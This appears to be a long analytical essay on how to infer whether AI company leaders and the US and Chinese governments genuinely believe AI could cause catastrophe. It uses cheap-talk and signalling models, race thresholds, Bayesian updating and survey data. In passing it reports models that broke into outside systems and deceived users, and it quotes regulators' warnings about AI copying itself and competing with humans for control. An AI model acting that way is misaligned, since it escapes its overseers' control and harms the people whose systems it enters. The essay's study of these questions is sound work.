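### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

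Talk of danger can be good for business because it implies that the product is powerful, which may attract investors, and it can win over customers and recruits who want a careful company. Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The leader of a large company might also hope that such talk leads to regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused Amodei of overhyping the risks to help his business. He replied that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what he had said.

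Company leaders and staff also have reasons to understate the risks. Alarming statements may put off customers and recruits or lead governments to impose rules that hurt the company, and a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them in court. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Amodei made a similar charge in September 2026, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

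We can't assume that these motives cancel out. Amodei could have had reasons to say 25% whether he believed 10% or 40%. His account of Coxon's resignation shows how concern for reputation can affect even a candid answer. He told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. In the post, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks better than OpenAI's, but also that neither company was acting responsibly.

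### Was Hubinger sincere?

Hubinger made his statement weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that many commentators called the statement either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing".

The timing is weak evidence for either explanation, since a marketing campaign might well start just before a share sale, but a sincere employee might also speak up the day after a colleague resigned over the same fear. State of AI argues that no bank preparing such a sale would want the company's head of alignment to say this, and that Anthropic's silence suggested it had not kept up with events. The argument about the banks seems right, but the silence was brief. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company soon defended itself by pointing to its testing for dangerous capabilities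 and its safety policy.

The content of Hubinger's remarks is better evidence. A company that used fear to sell its products would want people to think that AI is dangerous and that the company can control it. Hubinger said instead that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, which is hard to explain as advertising. He also said that the risk from current models was low. That suits a company selling them, but someone whose real worry was superintelligence would also say it.

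Private records would help more. The marketing theory would look weak if Hubinger had given the same odds in internal messages years before anyone planned a share sale, or if he repeated them after the sale at a time when doing so would hurt the share price. His personal decisions might also be informative, as they were when American physicists sent their families out of Chicago in 1942.

A statement can be both sincere and useful to the company. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so it doesn't need to ask them to sound worried, and Hubinger's opinion is a poor guide to opinion at other companies. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern rises with seniority. This is a belief about what other people believe, and he formed it mostly among colleagues who chose to work at the same company.

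### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can be true, but it can be informative only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can convey.

To apply their model here, suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the government considers every value equally likely. The government wants regulation exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants it 10 points stricter, perhaps because this would hold back smaller rivals. If the government believed the company's reports, a company that knew the danger was 20 would say 30. The government would expect this exaggeration, so it couldn't trust the company to report the exact danger.

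In this example, the company can credibly give only a vague report of whether the danger is below or above 30. The government responds with a strictness of 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 30, the company would like a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the danger is on. If such a company gives a figure of "25%", a listener can conclude only that the danger is under 30%.

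| How much stricter than warranted the company wants regulation to be | Ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | None |

The ranges are narrowest at the low end because a speaker with a reason to exaggerate is most believable when saying there is little danger. If the company instead wants regulation 2 points looser than warranted, the table's first row reverses, and the lowest range becomes 0 to 36. The direction of the bias matters for race models, where the thresholds often lie below 15%. A leader slightly biased towards alarm could credibly tell us whether the risk is above 4%, but one equally biased towards reassurance could not, and with AI companies we often don't know which kind of leader is speaking.

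A costly signal is more convincing because someone who didn't mean it would lose by sending it. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth 5 to a company and that delaying a new model costs 8 in lost sales. A company that considers the model harmless loses 3 overall by delaying it. A company that sees a 6% chance of an accident costing 100 also avoids an expected loss of 6, so it gains 3 overall, and only this company delays. If the delay cost 4, both companies would delay, and observers couldn't tell which one was worried.

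By this standard, Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than Hubinger's post, because Coxon gave up his job and left the AI industry. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, which some people would consider a reward, but few people would leave a company about to hold a huge share sale to warn of a danger they didn't believe in.

### What Anthropic told investors

Statements in a prospectus carry far more legal risk than statements in interviews, because under US law investors can sue a company, and the directors and officers who sign the prospectus, if it is misleading. State of AI therefore argued that Anthropic's candour, which had brought it no penalty for five years, would soon become a legal risk.

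Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the section has about 70,000 words, while Meta's had fewer than 16,000. Anthropic wrote of concerns that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

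No one at Anthropic says in that sentence that they believe it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company wrote that people had raised the concerns "both within our organization" and outside it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally, and plays down the danger. Most of the filing's other warnings concern harm to the business, such as lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation.

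Investors who lose money can also sue over a risk that the company left out, but hardly anyone sues over a listed risk that never materialised. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't show that the managers think the event is likely. Extinction is still an unusual risk to list, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go so far. Anthropic may have had little choice, because after Hubinger's post, leaving the subject out would have contradicted the company's own head of alignment. If that is why Anthropic included the warning, it isn't independent evidence of what the leadership believes.

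No shareholder could sue a company after human extinction, so legal liability has the same flaw as a bet on the end of the world. The filing is more informative about disasters that courts and shareholders would survive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Investors could lose money in such an accident, so Anthropic had a legal reason to get the warning right.

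So an analyst has to choose between a number from a named person who risks little by misstating it and a legal document with no number and no indication of whose belief it expresses.

### What building AI reveals about belief

Since AI company leaders' statements are unreliable, one could instead infer their beliefs from their actions. On this argument, anyone who thought AI had a 25% chance of ending in disaster would stop building it, so leaders who keep building must think the chance is lower.

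The economist Charles Manski has explained why such inferences fail. Many combinations of beliefs and preferences lead to the same choice, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which combination produced it. In his 2004 article *Measuring Expectations*, he recommended asking people for their probabilities directly.

If no rival would build either, a leader who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe should build only when 0.75*W* is greater than 0.25*D*, where *W* is the value of winning safely and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. *W* must therefore be more than a third of *D*. Most people would find it strange to value any victory at a third of the loss from human extinction, but the leader may expect AI to cure most diseases, perhaps including one that would otherwise kill the leader. Amodei's 25% also covers outcomes much milder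 than extinction, which makes the average loss smaller.

Musk said in March 2024 that he thought the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, which more or less means he thinks winning is worth the risk. A leader would also build if they put the risk at 1% and thought the loss would be 50 times as large as the gain from winning, or if they put the risk at 25% and thought the loss would be twice as large.

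### If a rival would build anyway

A leader might also think that stopping would achieve nothing. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic attributes a change of approach to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers.

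We can work out when this reasoning justifies building. Suppose that only the first system matters, and that the leader doesn't mind which company wins as long as the system is safe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the leader's own company builds the system, *r* the chance if a rival builds it, and *k* the chance that a rival builds it if the leader's company stops. Building is worth *W* − *p*(*W* + *D*). Stopping is worth *k* times *W* − *r*(*W* + *D*), since nothing happens if no rival builds. Building is better if

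*p* < *kr* + (1 − *k*)*p\**

where *p\** is the threshold *W*/(*W* + *D*) from the simple race model. The leader compares their own company's risk with a weighted average of the rival's risk and *p\**. The more certain it is that a rival would build, the more weight the rival's risk gets.

If a leader puts their own company's risk at 25% and considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, then *p\** is 10% and the leader would not build if everyone else stopped.

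| Chance that a rival builds anyway | The leader builds if the rival's risk is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 0% | never |

In the first row, *W* and *D* have no effect, and the decision depends only on whether the rival is more dangerous. A leader who is sure that a rival would build might therefore build whether they put their own company's risk at 1% or at 90%. The decision shows only that the leader considers the rival more dangerous.

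Every company can reason like this. If Anthropic and OpenAI each put their own risk at 25% and the other's at 30%, both will build, and at least one is wrong about which company is safer.

The formula also assumes that joining the race doesn't make the rival hurry. If the leader's company has a 50% chance of coming first and competition raises the rival's risk from 30% to 36%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 36% = 30.5%, slightly more than the 30% if the company had stayed out. In this example, staying in the race lowers the overall risk only if it adds less than five percentage points to the rival's risk.

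Some leaders also care who wins. Amodei told CNN that if the industry slowed too much, "the wrong people" would be in charge of the technology. If the leader in the table is certain the rival would build and sees no value in the rival's safe victory, the level of rival risk required for the leader to build falls from 25% to about 17%, so the leader would build even if the rival were somewhat more careful.

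### Calls to slow down and a shelved model

If everyone else stopped, a leader who builds only because rivals would do so anyway would be glad to stop too, while one who thinks winning is worth the risk would keep building. The events of 2026 are a partial test of which motive leaders have.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Hassabis supported his proposals, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* Musk also supported them. Leaders trapped in a race they would rather leave would be expected to act this way, but so would leaders with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, who prefer a joint slowdown to an open race but would most like only their rivals to slow down. A leader who calls for everyone to slow down gives up almost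 nothing until everyone agrees. If the leaders mean what they say, their support for a slowdown is evidence against Deadlock, in which both sides prefer the open race.

One part of Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic sooner than the rest. He proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI companies' systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic will do this without waiting for its rivals, while the rest of the plan depends on the whole industry. A company that intended to cheat on a slowdown would have more to fear from resident evaluators than an honest one, so the offer is a reasonably good signal that Anthropic would comply with a slowdown. But the offer might also reassure customers and investors enough to make up for the burden.

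Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The release doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since a leader who wanted a joint slowdown but was sure that rivals would carry on without one would have done the same. The article also reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week in July went to safety. That figure is hard to interpret too, because some safety work needs people more than computers.

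OpenAI's conduct in the same months was mixed. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. In late September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

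Holding back a finished model is expensive, so the decision probably reflects a belief that releasing it would have been a mistake. But a model that deceives its users or breaks into computers can bring lawsuits and lose customers, so a company would have good reason to shelve it even if its leaders thought the chance of human extinction was zero. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model in November. A decision to abandon the more powerful model already in training would have been better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think about the risk of extinction.

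### What market prices reveal

Investors stake their own money, but prices may be no better than interviews for measuring how likely they think extinction is. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Its riskier debt seems to yield about 8.5%. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 25% and one who puts it at zero could both accept that yield, because every other investment would also be worthless after extinction.

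Economy-wide interest rates might provide a little more information. People who see a 10% chance of dying within a decade, or about 1% a year, have less reason to save and might want roughly one percentage point more interest before they lend. Hopes of rapid growth would also raise interest rates, so a rise would not show whether investors expected growth or feared death. Either way, rates reflect the beliefs of investors, hardly any of whom decide whether a company trains its next model.

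## What Beijing and Washington believe about AI and about each other

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have more power over the race than any company leader, but neither has publicly given odds of an AI catastrophe. Analysts have to infer what they and their governments believe from speeches, regulations, articles in official journals and remarks to reporters. The people behind these were rarely trying to explain those beliefs, and some had reasons to mislead.

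### Chinese sources, from Xi down to the engineers

The table ranks the Chinese evidence by the authority of the people who produced it. The last column shows whether they were talking about the success of AI, the harm it might do, or the rival.

| Source | Main point | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI must stay under human control, and no country should put its own security above others' | Success, harm and the rival |
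| The internet regulator's safety frameworks, 2024–2026 | Future AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | Mainly harm |
| Article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival | Harm |
| Article by the state security minister, September 2026 | Hostile powers could use AI against the Party and the country | The rival, and the harm it could do |
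| Engineers' and executives' remarks, 2026 | China is behind, so the worst dangers are still distant | Success and harm |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A minister outranks a regulator, but the minister was writing as head of one security service, while the regulator has published much the same warning three years in a row.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and said AI should always remain under human control, NDTV reports. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that he also hoped AI would become a "mighty force" for human well-being. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026) adds that he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which the reporters took as a criticism of American limits on chip exports. Xi's belief matters more than anyone else's in China,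 but these remarks are consistent with almost any estimate of the risk. A leader could call for human control whether he put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in five.

The safety frameworks come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The 2026 version mentions AI's growing ability to deceive. NDTV concludes that the authorities take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. That seems right, and three versions in a row are harder to dismiss as a gesture than one speech would be. But a regulator lists dangers for much the same reason that a lawyer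 lists them in a prospectus, and "cannot be ruled out" is not a probability. (The 2024 version mentions the rival too, since it counts other countries' export restrictions among the risks to China's AI supply chain.)

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published a warning that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Specialists disagree about how significant this is, as jacquesthibs (2026) explains in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. The translation is also uncertain,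 because some Chinese readers take the key term to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in the regulator's magazine on 13 September. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), it opens by describing AI as a new arena for rivalry among the major powers. Chen warned that adversaries could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, and that countries leading in AI might cite national security to justify technology controls, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He didn't mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*.

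Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who concluded that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and not as a shared humanitarian mission. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America disagrees with commentators who think China cares only about protecting the Party. In an Arabic-language column, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, she points to a report from the same September, linked to the internet regulator, that covers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Gao and Sacks may both be right, because Gao is describing a security service, which looks for enemies, and Sacks is describing a technical regulator, which looks for failures. An estimate of what "Beijing" fears therefore depends on which of these offices Xi listens to.

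The people who understand the technology best have the least authority. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told reporters an existential threat seems distant because their models trail American ones by months or more. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. We can't tell from such remarks how dangerous the speakers think superintelligence would be, because an engineer could consider today's Chinese systems harmless and still think superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

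Chinese technologists are more specific about success. At a conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that China had plenty of talent but perhaps too few people willing to take very risky bets, and that advanced chipmaking was a bottleneck, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said overtaking the United States is "just a matter of time". Ren gave no deadline, so he and Lin don't necessarily disagree.

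None of these people called for a slowdown. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development was the main thing and that fears should not hold it back. He would restrict only systems that might escape their design limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated AI as a new engine of growth in *The intelligent economy* (2026). A government that expected both large benefits and a serious danger might well publish both articles. But they do not show which expectation matters more to the leadership, and its choice in a race depends on that.

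### Whether China is racing to AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Others soon cited the recommendation to argue for deeper government involvement, as in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several China specialists dispute the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI. The national plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government hasn't put the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also spend far less than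 their American rivals. Sheehan says that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

This is good evidence about official priorities, but weaker evidence about companies or secret programmes. Mint reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are beginning to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The critics were therefore probably right about 2024, but their conclusion may be going out of date.

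"Racing to AGI" also conflates wanting AGI with believing that whoever gets it first will dominate the other. A government can want AGI without believing this. Transformer reports that Chinese policymakers treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. In the RAND model, the temptation to accelerate is proportional to how much better it is to come first than second, so a leadership that saw AI as similar to electricity would be easier to hold to an agreement, even if it wanted AGI just as much.

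Americans who assume that Beijing sees the prize as they do may be repeating the mistake of Allied scientists, who judged the German programme by their own. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington repeatedly mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole country. When she asked people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. If they have no threshold in mind, a better estimate of China's progress may not change what the United States does.

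The claim may also be self-fulfilling. Sacks was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published an AI plan, which it opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that one Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

### Trump's statements and a survey of security professionals

Trump has been blunter than Xi. On 10 September 2026, when reporters asked if he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." Mason (2026) reports in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* that he worried instead that the United States might not win, though he thought it was about a year ahead. He told another reporter that "we'll always have something to stop them".

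Taken literally, this would put him in Deadlock. If he sees no risk of catastrophe and gives the United States an 80% chance of winning, an open race is worth 0.8*W* − 0.2*L* to him, where *W* is the value of winning and *L* is the loss if China wins. He would prefer that race to an agreement under which nobody builds, unless *L* is more than four times *W*.

But a president has reasons to sound confident, such as reassuring investors, and his advisers disagree. An unnamed industry source told the Los Angeles Times, in *'It's going to be fine'* (2026), that most of the administration wants to go faster, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director are the most concerned. The source also doubted that Trump understood the technology. This is an outsider's opinion of what officials believe, from someone whose industry has a stake in the policy.

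The closest thing to a measurement is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 national security professionals responded. Almost half had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

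That is a much milder event than extinction, so a 5% estimate here reflects less alarm than the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. The more useful result is that, among respondents who also said how much risk they would tolerate, 61% put the risk at or above that level. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute's press release, describes this level as the respondents' threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

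The answer to the tolerance question is meant to be close to the threshold *p\**, which researchers usually have to guess from how bad they think a catastrophe would seem to the person. They can then compare it directly with the person's risk estimate. A respondent who estimates the risk at 3% and would tolerate 2% should want to stop, while one who estimates it at 8% and would tolerate 10% should want to carry on. Anyone who saw only their risk estimates would think the second respondent had more reason to stop.

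At most 40% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, yet 61% put it at or above their tolerance. If those who answered both questions are typical of the rest, at least 21% gave an estimate below 5% and a tolerance no higher than that estimate. For these people, such a catastrophe must be more than 19 times as bad as American leadership is good.

The 61% figure includes everyone whose two answers were equal. Ties are common when people choose round numbers, so the share who found the risk strictly unacceptable could be much smaller. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine points or more. Respondents may also have made different assumptions about what China would do if the United States eased off. Someone who expects China to carry on will tolerate more risk than someone who expects it to ease off too.

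The larger problem is that the respondents don't make the final decisions about AI policy. They include former officials and retired officers as well as people now in government, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Some complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise, which suggests they thought those officials saw things differently. They also answered before the summer's incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. The survey is strong evidence that American security experts see some danger. But Trump could disagree with all of their answers, and in September he said more or less the opposite.

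### Each side suspects the other's caution

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace but argued that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He also wanted to keep the limits on chip exports. Two days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Chen Qingrui (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

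Amodei says he wants to preserve the American lead, which supports part of this reading but doesn't show that he exaggerated the danger. Someone who feared both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory would propose the same limited slowdown. Chinese analysts seem to know what American hawks fear. The podcast host Kaiser Kuo, interviewed in *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, says they understand the argument that a totalitarian China would use AI to enslave everyone if it won the AI race.

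Trump has a similar suspicion about calls for restraint. He wrote in September that a "sick conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that on the 24th, before his summit with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. After the summit he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If "they" means the Chinese, he described Beijing's wishes in two incompatible ways within three days. But he may have meant his American critics, so an analyst who coded the remark as a belief about Beijing could be wrong.

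The size of the lead makes these suspicions hard to dispel. If the United States is a year ahead, an American proposal to freeze development would keep it ahead, and a Chinese proposal would stop the leader, so each side can dismiss the other's warnings as self-serving. An American offer to pause for longer than the lead would be more convincing, because a country that cared only about winning would not make it, but Amodei ruled it out. A commentary in Global Times attributes many conflicts over AI to misunderstanding, entirely on the American side, rather than to opposed interests. If it is right that opposed interests are not the cause, the two governments may be in something like one of Bennett's hypergames, in which each player has a different understanding of the game.

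### The Shenzhen meeting in two versions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese record reported in Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa adds in *Доналд Тръмп* that Trump wanted to expand cooperation on AI, energy and farm products.

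The White House had not published its own record when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards, so the American version comes from remarks to the press. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record is short and adds little detail about either point. The record also leaves out AI chips, although Washington had tightened its export rules three days before the meeting.

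In both versions, the leaders discussed common precautions, and neither government had much to gain by inventing that. Neither version includes an estimate of the danger. In November Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which suggests he had some concerns. He may have changed his mind in ten weeks. He may also have wanted a friendly summit after his party's midterm losses, and a promise of unspecified guardrails is a small commitment.

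### How analysts estimate a foreign leadership's beliefs

Governments were trying to judge their rivals' beliefs long before AI. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action that a deceiver could produce as easily as an honest actor, such as a speech about human control of AI. An index is evidence that the observer believes is hard to fake because it is tied to the actor's actual abilities or intentions. If Beijing halted a promising training run at one of its own companies, that would be a fairly good index of fear. Jervis warned that actors learn which indices their rivals watch and then try to manipulate those indices.

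In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She found that leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies relied on military capabilities, which they were good at counting. If this still holds, Trump's view of what Xi believes may depend more on their three meetings in 2026 than on anything in *Qiushi*. His intelligence agencies may be counting chips and data centres, which show what China could build but reveal very little about how dangerous Xi thinks it would be.

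A lack of evidence can also mislead. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis examined the mistaken American belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraqi concealment. Someone convinced that China has a secret AGI programme could likewise assume that its published plans don't mention the programme because Beijing is hiding it, and then nothing Beijing published could count against the belief.

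In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and several colleagues examined almost 900,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to a few broad categories, like those intelligence agencies use, made them less accurate. The official American guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. If *p\** is 10%, an analyst who reports that China's leaders consider a catastrophe "very unlikely" hasn't said whether the leaders' estimate is above or below that threshold.

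In experiments with national security professionals in 2017, Friedman and two colleagues found that those who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

An estimate of a foreign leader's belief needs to quantify both the probability that the leader gives to catastrophe and the analyst's confidence in that figure. "Xi puts the risk at 5%" is a much stronger claim than "there is a 60% chance that Xi puts the risk somewhere between 2% and 10%".

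### From one article to a range

Bayes' rule shows how far a single document should move such an estimate. Suppose that before the *Qiushi* article appeared, an analyst gave a 50% chance that China's leadership put the risk of catastrophe below 2%, a 30% chance that it put the risk between 2% and 10%, and a 20% chance that it put the risk above 10%. All the figures in this example are invented.

The analyst then estimates how likely the Party would be to publish such an article in each case, perhaps 10%, 30% and 60%. Multiplying each estimate by the corresponding starting probability gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, which add up to 0.26. The new probability that the leadership is in the most worried group is 0.12 divided by 0.26, or 46%, up from 20% before the article.

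That calculation assumes that the leaders' beliefs decide whether the article appears. Censorship weakens the link. Worried leaders might fear a panic and tell the censors to stop alarming articles. Suppose the censors would block half of them if the leadership put the risk above 10%, and none otherwise. The chance of publication in the most worried case then falls from 60% to 30%, the same as in the middle case. (If they blocked half of all such articles whatever the leaders believed, the result would still be 46%, because only the ratios between the three chances matter.)

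The article may also have been staged, which would make it even weaker evidence of what the Party's leaders believe. It appeared three days before Trump and Xi met, when the Party might have wanted to look responsible. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the Party would have published it for diplomatic reasons, regardless of what its leaders thought.

| | Below 2% | 2–10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
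| Before the article | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After it, at face value | 19% | 35% | 46% |
| Allowing for censorship | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Allowing for staging | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| Allowing for both | 44% | 33% | 22% |

After allowing for both censorship and staging, the article raises the chance that the leadership is very worried by only about two percentage points. An analyst who can't tell how much censorship and staging there was should report a range of 22% to 46% for that chance. If *p\** is 10%, the same range applies to the chance that the leadership has Stag Hunt preferences in the simple threshold model. It probably doesn't, but the analyst couldn't be very confident of that.

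Censorship does more to weaken the evidence from silence. If no such article had appeared, an analyst who ignored censorship would have lowered the estimated chance that the leadership was very worried from 20% to 11%. An analyst who allowed for censorship would have lowered it only to about 17%. The real censors may be more permissive than those in the example, at least when the warnings come from foreigners. In September 2026 a Chinese state news site reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity, as another of Cowhig's translations shows.

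A second article would be further evidence only if the Party might have decided differently about it. An analyst who took two such warnings at face value and treated them as independent would put the chance that the leadership is very worried at 69%. If both came from one instruction to editors, the correct figure would still be 46% at most.

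## Experiments and role-play exercises

Nobody can check an estimate of what Xi or Trump believes against the belief itself, but researchers can check estimates in other settings. In an experiment, they can set the odds themselves. In a role-play exercise, they see every player's secret moves, and in an old dispute, they know how it ended.

### A race with known odds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, put them in pairs, and had each person run a company in a technological race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, 44% of whom were South African.

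In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player's company one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more than a Safe choice in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

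The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

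The players face a different game under each of the three maximums. The table shows the expected points if each player had to pick one policy and keep to it for nine rounds, along with the share of participants' actual choices that were Unsafe.

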